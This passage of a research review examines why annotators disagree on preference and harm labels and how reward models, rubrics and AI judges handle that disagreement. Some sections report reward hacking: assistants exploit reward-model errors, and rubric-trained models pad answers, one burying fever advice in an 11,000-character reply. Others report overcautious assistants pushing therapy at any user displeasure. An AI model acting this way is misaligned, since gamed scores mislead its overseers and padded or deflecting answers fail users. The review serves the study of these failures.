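Slips could produce many splits. Suppose that all four annotators have the same preference on every pair, but each slips 12% of the time, the average rate that Gordon and colleagues estimated for toxicity labels. All four would then choose the same response only about 60% of the time. The other 40% of pairs would have at least one dissenter, which is almost exactly MultiPref's rate of splits. The same slip rate would give a kappa of 0.58 on a two-way choice. MultiPref's weighted kappa is much lower, at 0.268, so slips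 are unlikely to be the whole explanation, although the two figures are not strictly comparable.

Disagreement about facts may also be more common than the table suggests. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier finding that people's ratings of a response's correctness almost perfectly match their ratings of its overall quality. If so, annotators who disagree about which response is better usually also disagree about which is more correct. They may disagree about the facts, or people who dislike a response may also mark it down for accuracy.

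Two other results support the researchers' conclusion. In 74 of 500 MultiPref pairs and 69 of 576 HelpSteer2 pairs in the test data, at least one annotator strongly preferred the first response and at least one strongly preferred the second, which is hard to explain as indecision between similarly good responses. The researchers also trained reward models to predict how much annotators' opinions of a response would vary. Given one strongly split pair and one on which annotators agreed, the best models identified the split pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2. If the disagreement came only from random slips, no model could do better than 50%. Something in the text therefore divides people, though the effect is modest.

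### Asking people what they want

The participants in PRISM did state their preferences in words. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed short instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote for an imagined AI model. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and most other values each appeared in fewer than a quarter of the instructions. A low figure doesn't mean that people reject a value, because they wrote only about 40 words on average. Someone who asks for a friendly tone presumably wants true answers too.

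Open conflict is better evidence that people disagree about values. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found such conflict over how human an AI should seem and how strict its safety limits should be. Some people asked for firm limits, while others rejected them as censorship or political correctness. They disagreed about what an AI ought to do, which no fact about a particular response would settle.

People who used the same word also meant different things by it. Some who wanted truthfulness asked for sourced claims, some for expert opinion, and some for unpopular views. Two such people could read a sourced summary of expert opinion, agree that every sentence was accurate, and rate it differently for truthfulness. Many participants also distinguished what an AI should do by default from what it should do on request, but they can't express this by choosing between two responses.

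Identifying values from free text itself requires judgment. When two researchers independently coded a tenth of the answers, their agreement had a kappa of only 0.49.

### Borderline harms

Harm ratings leave more room for differences in values. For *PLURIHARMS* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues had 100 people in the United States rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Raters were told to assume that an AI assistant would answer helpfully and accurately. Ghafouri and colleagues later examined these ratings for consistency. A language model had written the prompts in series of increasing harm. One series about guns begins with a request for the legal steps to buy a gun, includes a question about whether private sales are really untraceable, and ends with a request for a guide to smuggling.

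Ratings rose with the intended level of harm, and people disagreed most at levels 0.4 to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of this pattern comes from the rating scale, because scores near 0 or 100 have less room to spread. Part may come from the prompts, because the examples that guided the language model describe the middle level as ambiguous in intent. Someone who asks about private gun sales may be curious or planning a crime, and annotators who guess differently will give different ratings even if they condemn the same crimes.

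Li and colleagues looked for what predicts a rating. Features of the prompt, such as whether it involved crime or harm to a child, explained 27.3% of the variance. Annotators' traits, including age, education, politics, empathy and moral outlook, explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when traits were allowed to act in combination. Annotators who had encountered more abuse online gave higher ratings on average, and those with more education gave lower ones.

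Even 6.9% may be too high. The 13 traits form 78 possible pairs, and the study had only 100 people. The model also did not account for each person contributing 150 related ratings, so some pairs of traits will seem to matter by chance.

People did not mostly agree, even though their traits explained only a small share of the variance. When the researchers replaced their chosen features with a much fuller statistical description of each prompt's text, it still explained only 39% of the variance. Perhaps half or more of the variance therefore comes from different people rating the same prompt differently.

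Some of this personal variation is stable. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 prompts and asked it to predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its average error was 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when it used everyone's average ratings. Individuals evidently have consistent tendencies that can't be predicted from their age, politics and questionnaire answers. Some of the improvement may come from how people use the scale, since someone who gives everything high scores is easy to predict but may not hold different values. Nobody rated a prompt twice in the main study, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error comes from slips and how much from personal standards that the model failed to learn.

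### How groups can differ when traits explain little

Other studies find clear differences between groups of people, which is compatible with the 2.3% for traits. Suppose two groups of equal size rate a prompt, with averages of 45 and 55 and a standard deviation of 25 points within each group. Group membership then explains less than 4% of the variance. But if a company counts ratings above 50 as harmful, about 42% of the first group and 58% of the second will call the prompt harmful, assuming the ratings follow a bell curve. The majority label therefore depends on which group the company hires, even though a person's group only weakly predicts their vote.

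Google's DICES dataset has enough annotators to study such groups. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The researchers recruited 123 people in the United States, balanced by age and ethnicity as far as possible, and excluded 19 for poor work. The other 104 judged every conversation. They marked about 60% of conversations safe and 33% unsafe, and were unsure about the rest.

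Which ethnic group agreed most internally depended on the measure. Latino annotators had the highest reliability coefficient, while White annotators had the largest share choosing the most popular answer and multiracial annotators had the smallest. These comparisons do not test whether people agree more within groups than across them, as they should if each group had its own shared values. More direct evidence comes from a study that Aroyo and colleagues cite, in which African American and LGBTQ annotators rated the toxicity of text differently from people in neither group.

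Some of the disagreement in DICES may come from the design of the task. Annotators answered 16 questions about each conversation, on topics from violence to the promotion of brands, and a single "yes" made the conversation unsafe. An annotator who mistakenly ticked "yes" on 1% of questions would call about 15% of safe conversations unsafe. Two annotators could also mark a conversation unsafe for different reasons, and their overall labels would still agree.

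The majority of annotators also disagreed with Google's safety experts on 34% of conversations. The experts saw a danger that the majority did not in 30% of all conversations, and the majority saw one that the experts did not in only 4%. The experts write the guidelines for such work. They may have had stricter values, or they may just have known the rules better and recognised more violations. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need ways to distinguish sincere differences of belief from careless answers, poor task design and bad items.

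When a question is explicitly about values, groups can differ much more. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey that asked young Malaysians whether to keep special privileges for Malays and other indigenous peoples or treat all races and religions equally. Nationally, they split 49% to 48%, but 73% of young Malays wanted to keep the privileges, while 65% of young people in East Malaysia preferred equal treatment. Knowing someone's group helps predict their answer to this question much more than it would help predict how long they want a reply to be.

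### What discussion settles

Another way to test what a disagreement is about is to have the annotators discuss it. If one annotator overlooked a fact, a colleague can point it out, and the disagreement should end. A disagreement about values should be more likely to remain after discussion.

*Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which crowdworkers judged whether product reviews were sarcastic, and whether sentences stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. Only the sentence task came with a written definition. The researchers put workers into groups of three in which one disagreed with the other two. The workers exchanged arguments in two rounds of text chat, and each then privately chose a final label or called the case irresolvable. After some workers dropped out, 308 group discussions remained.

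Groups were less likely to agree when their members called the case subjective, blamed an unclear definition, or saw evidence on both sides. In the fitted model, if everyone in a group called a case subjective, the odds of resolving it were about 88% lower than if nobody did. The odds were about 77% lower for each of the other two reasons. One worker whose group did not agree wrote, "I think it depends on how people view sarcasm." Workers whose groups did agree often said that someone had pointed out a detail the others had missed or had gone back to the definition.

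These reasons may partly be excuses. Members gave them after the discussion, when they already knew how stubborn the others had been, and "subjective" is a natural description of an argument that was never resolved. Some members may also have agreed without being persuaded. Groups settled more cases when some members wrote much more than others, which could mean that one person explained the case well or that the rest gave up. The researchers had also offered a bonus for unanimous correct answers, which gave members an incentive to agree.

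Sarcasm disputes were no harder to resolve than disputes about the sentences, once the model accounted for the reasons workers gave. How subjective a task sounds is therefore a poor guide to whether people can settle a particular disagreement. But neither task involves values much, and neither did the summary comparisons on which OpenAI's researchers reached about 95% agreement after discussion.

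*Judgment Sieve* (2023) comes closer to harm labels because one of its two tasks was rating the toxicity of online comments. The other was rating how similar two words are. Small groups of crowdworkers discussed items on which they disagreed and wrote guidelines for later annotators. The study added either context or these guidelines, depending on what made each item uncertain. Among the most uncertain tenth of items, disagreement fell by 22.2% for word similarity but only 11.2% for toxicity. Differences of value could explain the smaller drop for toxicity, but so could less useful guidelines. The later annotators were also following guidelines that two or three other people had written, so some may have complied without being convinced.

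### Signal or faulty instrument?

Many researchers now argue that companies should keep disagreement in their data instead of removing it by majority vote. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) traces disagreement about hate speech and emotion partly to annotators' value systems, and proposes predicting each annotator's labels separately. It also describes a case that has more to do with knowledge. When labelling tweets about gangs, people from the communities discussed drew on their own experience and chose different labels from graduate students. They may have understood phrases that the students did not. Averaging the two sets of labels would discard what the better-informed group knew.

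The usual way of training a reward model discards information about which pairs divided annotators. When Zhang and colleagues trained one on MultiPref's combined labels, it gave its preferred response an average 80% chance of winning on split pairs and 79% on pairs where no annotator had rejected the majority's choice.

Researchers need evidence beyond the labels to show that disagreement reflects annotators' standards. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) uses the words that annotators highlighted as reasons for their labels. In the HateXplain dataset, three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. On 405 of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, annotators disagreed only over whether the post was hate speech or offensive. When two annotators labelled such a post differently, usually at least half of the words highlighted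 by either were highlighted by both. Muhumuza and colleagues infer that the annotators had read the same content but set different thresholds for hate speech.

This is good evidence that many of them had read the post, although even a hurried annotator will spot an obvious slur. It is weaker evidence about values, because both labels condemn the post. Two people may disapprove of the post equally but differ in how broadly they use the term "hate speech". A detailed guideline could remove that difference, as it did in Röttger and colleagues' experiment. Muhumuza and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out noise with three annotators per post.

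On the opposing view, some of the disagreement arises because annotators are forced to choose. Two people who find both responses equally acceptable, but have to pick one, will disagree half the time. Chua and colleagues instead had 20 Malaysians judge separately whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable, with three people assigned to each of 107 prompts. On average, participants accepted about two of the three responses. On 79% of the prompts, a majority approved at least two responses. For instance, both 1957 and 1963 can be acceptable answers to when Malaysia became independent, because Malaya gained independence in 1957 and joined other territories to form Malaysia in 1963.

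Chua and colleagues call this a hidden consensus, but the 79% does not show that participants agreed about which responses were acceptable. They accepted 65% of responses overall. If each had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. It is safer to conclude that individual participants usually didn't see the responses as mutually exclusive, so forcing them to choose would have produced conflicting labels even when their values didn't conflict.

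Kraus and Kroll suggest treating disagreement as noise when the answer can be observed, as in counting how often a name appears in a document, and as signal when annotators must draw on their own beliefs, as in identifying sexist language. Tasks such as recognising what is in an image fall between the two. They warn that subjective tasks also contain noise, and recommend pilot studies to find and remove it. Preference labels are hard to classify this way because one choice can mix all three types of task. In the tenant's case, annotators can check whether the link works, but they must rely on their own convictions to judge whether a threat is acceptable. A company could ask about each separately, and also ask whether both replies are acceptable, before treating a split vote as a difference of values.

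## Can labels with low agreement still serve as a check?

Labels with low agreement can still serve as a check if their errors average out. Suppose a company wants to know which of two models answers better, and the first really is better on 55% of requests. With error-free labels, about 400 comparisons would put the result two standard errors above 50%. Agreement of 63% implies that annotators pick the better response 76% of the time at best. At that accuracy, they would prefer the first model on 52.6% of requests, and the company would need about 1,500 comparisons. In general, if errors are independent and every pair is equally hard, the number of labels needed grows by a factor of 1/(2*a* − 1), where *a* is raw agreement. The company would need about four times as many labels at 63% agreement and about twice as many at 72.6%, which is still feasible in both cases.

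### How conflicting labels become a score

Most reward models do this averaging with the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, the source of the formula that turns the gap between two scores, r_A and r_B, into a chance of being preferred:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Suppose 73 of 100 annotators prefer A, and let P be the model's predicted probability that an annotator prefers A. Each vote for A raises the gap between the scores in proportion to 1 − P, and each vote for B lowers it in proportion to P. These effects balance when 73(1 − P) = 27P, so P settles at 0.73 and the gap at about 1. The 27 dissenting votes do no damage here, because they help determine how large the gap should be. With unanimous votes, the gap would keep growing for as long as training continued.

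Many datasets have only one label per pair, so most of the averaging happens across similar pairs. One annotator's mistake on the tenant's question matters little if the model has also learned from thousands of other comparisons between short and long replies.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that the formula assumes each judgment is the response's score plus random noise, with the same spread of noise for every response. Under this assumption, people disagree only when two scores are close. If half the annotators love a response and half hate it, the model has to treat it as average.

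### Anthropic's calibrated model

Anthropic's early labels are a good test of averaging because agreement on them was low. Bai and colleagues checked whether their reward models were calibrated, for example whether crowdworkers chose a response about 73% of the time when a model gave it a 73% chance of being chosen. On comparisons held out from training, the model trained only on helpfulness labels was very well calibrated, and the one trained on both helpfulness and harm labels was slightly underconfident. The largest model also agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, which is what we would expect if it had averaged out some of the crowdworkers' mistakes.

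Calibration here means how accurately a model predicts crowdworkers' choices. If crowdworkers prefer a reply with a dead link, a perfectly calibrated model will reward that reply.

The reward model's scores also became less reliable when Anthropic trained an assistant to maximise them. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained an assistant to maximise the first model's scores and used the second model to score the same responses. The two scores rose together for about 150,000 training samples. The first then rose above the second because the assistant had begun to exploit errors specific to the first model. Crowdworkers' ratings of a later series of assistants also didn't match a reward model's predictions.

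Averaging labels makes a comparison between two fixed models much more reliable than it makes a training target. Training favors responses with high scores, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. As training pushes harder for high scores, it produces more overrated responses. In an earlier phase of the project, assistants trained too hard on harmlessness recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

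The split-half test can't detect errors that both reward models share, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. If crowdworkers in both halves liked dead links, the two models' scores would rise together. To address this, Anthropic collected new labels on the latest assistant's responses roughly every week and retrained. In a controlled comparison with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained on the refreshed mixture. Fresh labels correct only the model's mistakes about what crowdworkers want, so the crowdworkers' own mistakes, such as liking dead links, would remain.

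### How much noise a reward model can absorb

Several researchers have corrupted labels to see how much noise reward models can tolerate. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that performance hardly changed until 30–40% of labels were reversed. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark was 84% with clean labels, 76% when half the labels were random, and 53% when all were random.

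*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) trained two reward models on Anthropic's labels after reversing different shares of them. The average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses halved when 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one, while accuracy barely changed. Wu interprets this as hidden damage that standard tests miss, but part of the drop is what a calibrated model should produce. If 90% of people prefer a response, the correct gap is 2.2. Reversing 16% of the labels lowers the share favouring that response to 77% and the correct gap to 1.2. Most labels still favour the same response, so accuracy should not change.

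Wu's other results are more worrying. As noise increased, the correlation between the smaller model's scores and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half were reversed and the labels carried no information. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing those on the clearest 30% left it largely intact. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that real disagreement is concentrated on complex or ambiguous prompts, so experiments that reverse labels at random probably understate the effect of real errors.

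Flipping some labels can even improve training. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that the 20% of comparisons with the weakest preferences hurt its reward model, and that flipping their labels improved it. For *RLTHF* (2025), researchers flipped the labels that their model contradicted (25% in Anthropic's data and 20% in OpenAI's summary data) and got better results from training on the flipped version. Presumably many of the flipped labels had been mistakes, but others may have recorded a minority taste, and flipping those replaced the annotator's preference with the majority's.

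### Errors that more votes make worse

Majority voting helps only when most annotators lean toward the right answer. If a fluent falsehood leads 60% of annotators to pick the worse response, a majority vote among three annotators will pick it 65% of the time. A vote among 101 will pick it about 98% of the time, so collecting more labels makes the company more confident in the wrong answer.

Asking annotators for their reasons may not expose such errors. Wu had 50 crowdworkers choose between pairs of responses and then justify each choice. On a fifth of the trials, the justification page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants noticed the swap only 9% of the time. One had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer to the planet Venus, but when shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, praised it as specific and accurate. The page didn't show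 the two responses side by side, so the experiment partly tested memory, but the result suggests that a plausible justification is weak evidence of a considered choice.

When people want different things, averaging can also give the highest score to a reply that few of them want. In an invented case, 45% of annotators want a four-sentence reply to the tenant, 45% want twelve sentences and 10% want eight. Everyone prefers the reply closest to their ideal length. The eight-sentence reply beats each of the others by 55% to 45%, so it scores highest, although 90% of annotators wanted a different length. That may be a fair compromise on length, but it is less attractive when some users want a firm refusal and others want full help, because a vague half-answer may serve neither group.

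Picking one winner per prompt can also hide how widely people accept the alternatives. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, the third response was the top choice on only 14 of 107 prompts, but participants accepted it 193 times, compared with 212 and 220 for the other two. Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, but one trained only on the winners would have learned little about the third response except that it usually lost.

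### What reward models miss on split pairs

A reward model could at least give the two responses in a pair similar scores when people disagree about which is better, but the Bradley-Terry model that Zhang and colleagues trained on MultiPref in their study of split preferences was as confident on split pairs as on agreed ones. It was less confident on pairs that most annotators had called a tie, at 66% compared with about 80%, so it had learned something about which responses are equally good but not about which ones divide opinion. Another type of model, trained on HelpSteer2 to predict scores from 1 to 5, did slightly better, with an average gap between scores of 1.57 on agreed pairs and 1.22 on split ones.

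These results are compatible with good calibration. A model that is 75% confident about each of 100 pairs is calibrated if people all agree with it on half of them and split evenly on the other half. Its 75% matches the average level of agreement but not the level for any single pair.

Distribution-valued reward models predict an average score and a spread for each response instead of a single score, so a reply that some people love and others hate can have a middling average and a wide spread. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the models that told split pairs from agreed ones 62–65% of the time were of this type. Standard models did so 40–49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The distribution-valued models were no better than standard ones at predicting which response people would choose, but a company could use their modest ability to detect contested preferences to set those pairs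 aside or ask more people about them.

Fang and colleagues point out that choices alone can't determine the size of the averages or the spreads, because doubling all of them leaves every predicted choice the same. They therefore also ask whether each response clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1, and 90% of people say a response clears the first and 30% the second. On a bell curve, only an average of about 0.71 and a spread of about 0.55 fit both percentages. Adding these questions improved reward models and the assistants trained with them on four datasets. However, the researchers took the extra answers from other reward models and AI judges, so the spreads depend partly on how well those represent people. Even an accurate spread doesn't show whether people disagree because of slips, tastes or values.

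### Can AI judges apply written rules consistently?

Companies can also write rules for what they want and have an AI model, usually called a judge, apply them. Detailed guidelines greatly raised agreement among people labelling hate speech, and a model can process a much longer document without the fatigue a person would feel. But using an AI judge doesn't by itself remove disagreement. In Zhang and colleagues' study, an AI judge picked a winner on 74% of the MultiPref pairs that split annotators and 73% of those they agreed on, so it was no better than the reward models at recognising a contested choice.

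In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested how consistently judges apply a model specification, a company's published document on how its models should behave. They generated hundreds of thousands of requests that force a choice between two worthwhile values. They then gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro OpenAI's full specification and asked whether responses from OpenAI's models complied with it. On 5,000 responses, pairs of judges agreed 67.5% to 76.8% of the time. Fleiss's kappa was 0.42, about the same as the 0.45 for OpenAI's contractors in 2022, who had no such document.

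The researchers designed the requests to expose conflicts in the rules, so agreement on everyday requests should be higher. Some of the disagreement also came from differences in strictness, since Claude flagged 48% of responses as non-compliant or ambiguous and the other two judges flagged about 36%. But Zhang, Sleight and colleagues read the disputed cases and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the specification, not from oversights. In one, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied it. o3 found this acceptable because the curriculum contained nothing false, while Claude judged that leaving out established theories violated the requirement of factual accuracy. A more capable judge could not settle this by reading more carefully if the specification doesn't cover omissions. OpenAI could settle it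 by deciding whether such omissions are acceptable and adding a rule to the specification.

Agreement on compliance can also leave out much of what matters. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all of OpenAI's models declined to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested safer forms of protection, while others only refused. The judges rated all of these responses compliant, although some were far more useful.

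### Rubrics raise agreement, but not always quality

Since 2025, developers have increasingly trained models using rubrics written for each request. An AI judge checks whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of the results. *Autorubric* (2026) describes such rewards as interpretable but "not deterministically verifiable", unlike rewards from a program that runs tests.

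Breaking a judgment into small questions produces high agreement. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared several judges with the majority vote of a panel of three leading models. The stronger judges agreed with the panel on about 92% of criteria. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge they used for training, agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

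As a judge, GPT-4o-mini made more errors as training on medical questions went on. Among the criteria it newly marked as met, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Even with the strong judge, higher rubric scores did not mean better answers. Panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained about one point for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness.

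This is probably because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for including something, and less than 9% for being correct or leaving something out. It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way it could mislead. The judges could therefore agree almost perfectly about whether a response mentioned dehydration, even though the rubric did not measure whether the response was good. All of these verdicts come from AI models, so the preference for shorter answers could partly be a bias of those models.

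*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal and traced much of it to the weighted sum. Training raised a small model's score on detailed medical rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, written by physicians and not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text. Under a weighted sum, a model can make up for missing the crucial decision by adding easy items such as a reminder to drink water. When the researchers grouped the same criteria and gave credit for a group only if a response met every criterion in it, the model recovered about a third of the loss.

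Whether rubric training helps depends on the subject and sometimes on who is judging. Two AI judges compared the trained and untrained models' answers without seeing any rubric:

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | 0% | 1% |

Both judges rated the model's writing as better after rubric training, but they reached opposite conclusions about science. *Autorubric* also reports that training on rubrics for following instructions did not lower scores on eight of nine types of instruction in a separate test that programs can mark.

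The choice of judge affects the trained model too. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same model with the same medical rubrics and five different judges. The final scores ranged from 0.296 to 0.339, compared with 0.257 before training, so the best judge produced about twice the improvement of the worst. Averaging two judges gave 0.307, between their separate results of 0.296 and 0.338. The researchers got a better result, 0.347, when they instead treated disagreement as a warning and left out the roughly 5% of responses on which the two judges disagreed most.

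### When a judge agrees with people as often as people do

Developers usually validate an AI judge by comparing it with human labels, and often report that it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), for example, the judge agreed with human annotators on 86.7% of rule violations (kappa 0.71), and pairs of annotators agreed on 88.9% (kappa 0.76).

A judge can agree with experts about as often as they agree with each other and still miss labels on which they agree. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) had a judge and two experts sort responses into four categories according to what happened to a model's claim after a user challenged it. Kappa was 0.52 between the judge and an expert, and 0.54 between the two experts. But on the responses where both experts gave the same label, the judge gave that label only 44.9% of the time. With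 the four categories reduced to two, it matched them 85.2% of the time. The experts disagreed with each other enough that comparing the kappas hid the judge's failures on cases that people found clear.

Testing a judge on items where people agree is therefore more informative. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation and were unanimous on about a quarter of them. On those turns, the judge matched their label 63% of the time on a graded scale and 93% of the time when it had only two options. Occasionally people agree on nearly everything. The nine annotators in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) gave scores with an average correlation of 0.967, so any large gap between their scores and an AI judge's is probably due to the judge.

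Agreement above the human rate is harder to interpret. A judge that always picked the better response would score above the human rate, but so could one that had learned to favour long, confident answers, if most people favour them too. And a judge that noticed false claims that most people miss would score lower for it, because it would match their labels less often. The members of Mahmoud and colleagues' panel match human graders about as well as graders match each other on similar tests, so where the panel and a grader differ, we can't tell from the human labels alone which of them is wrong.
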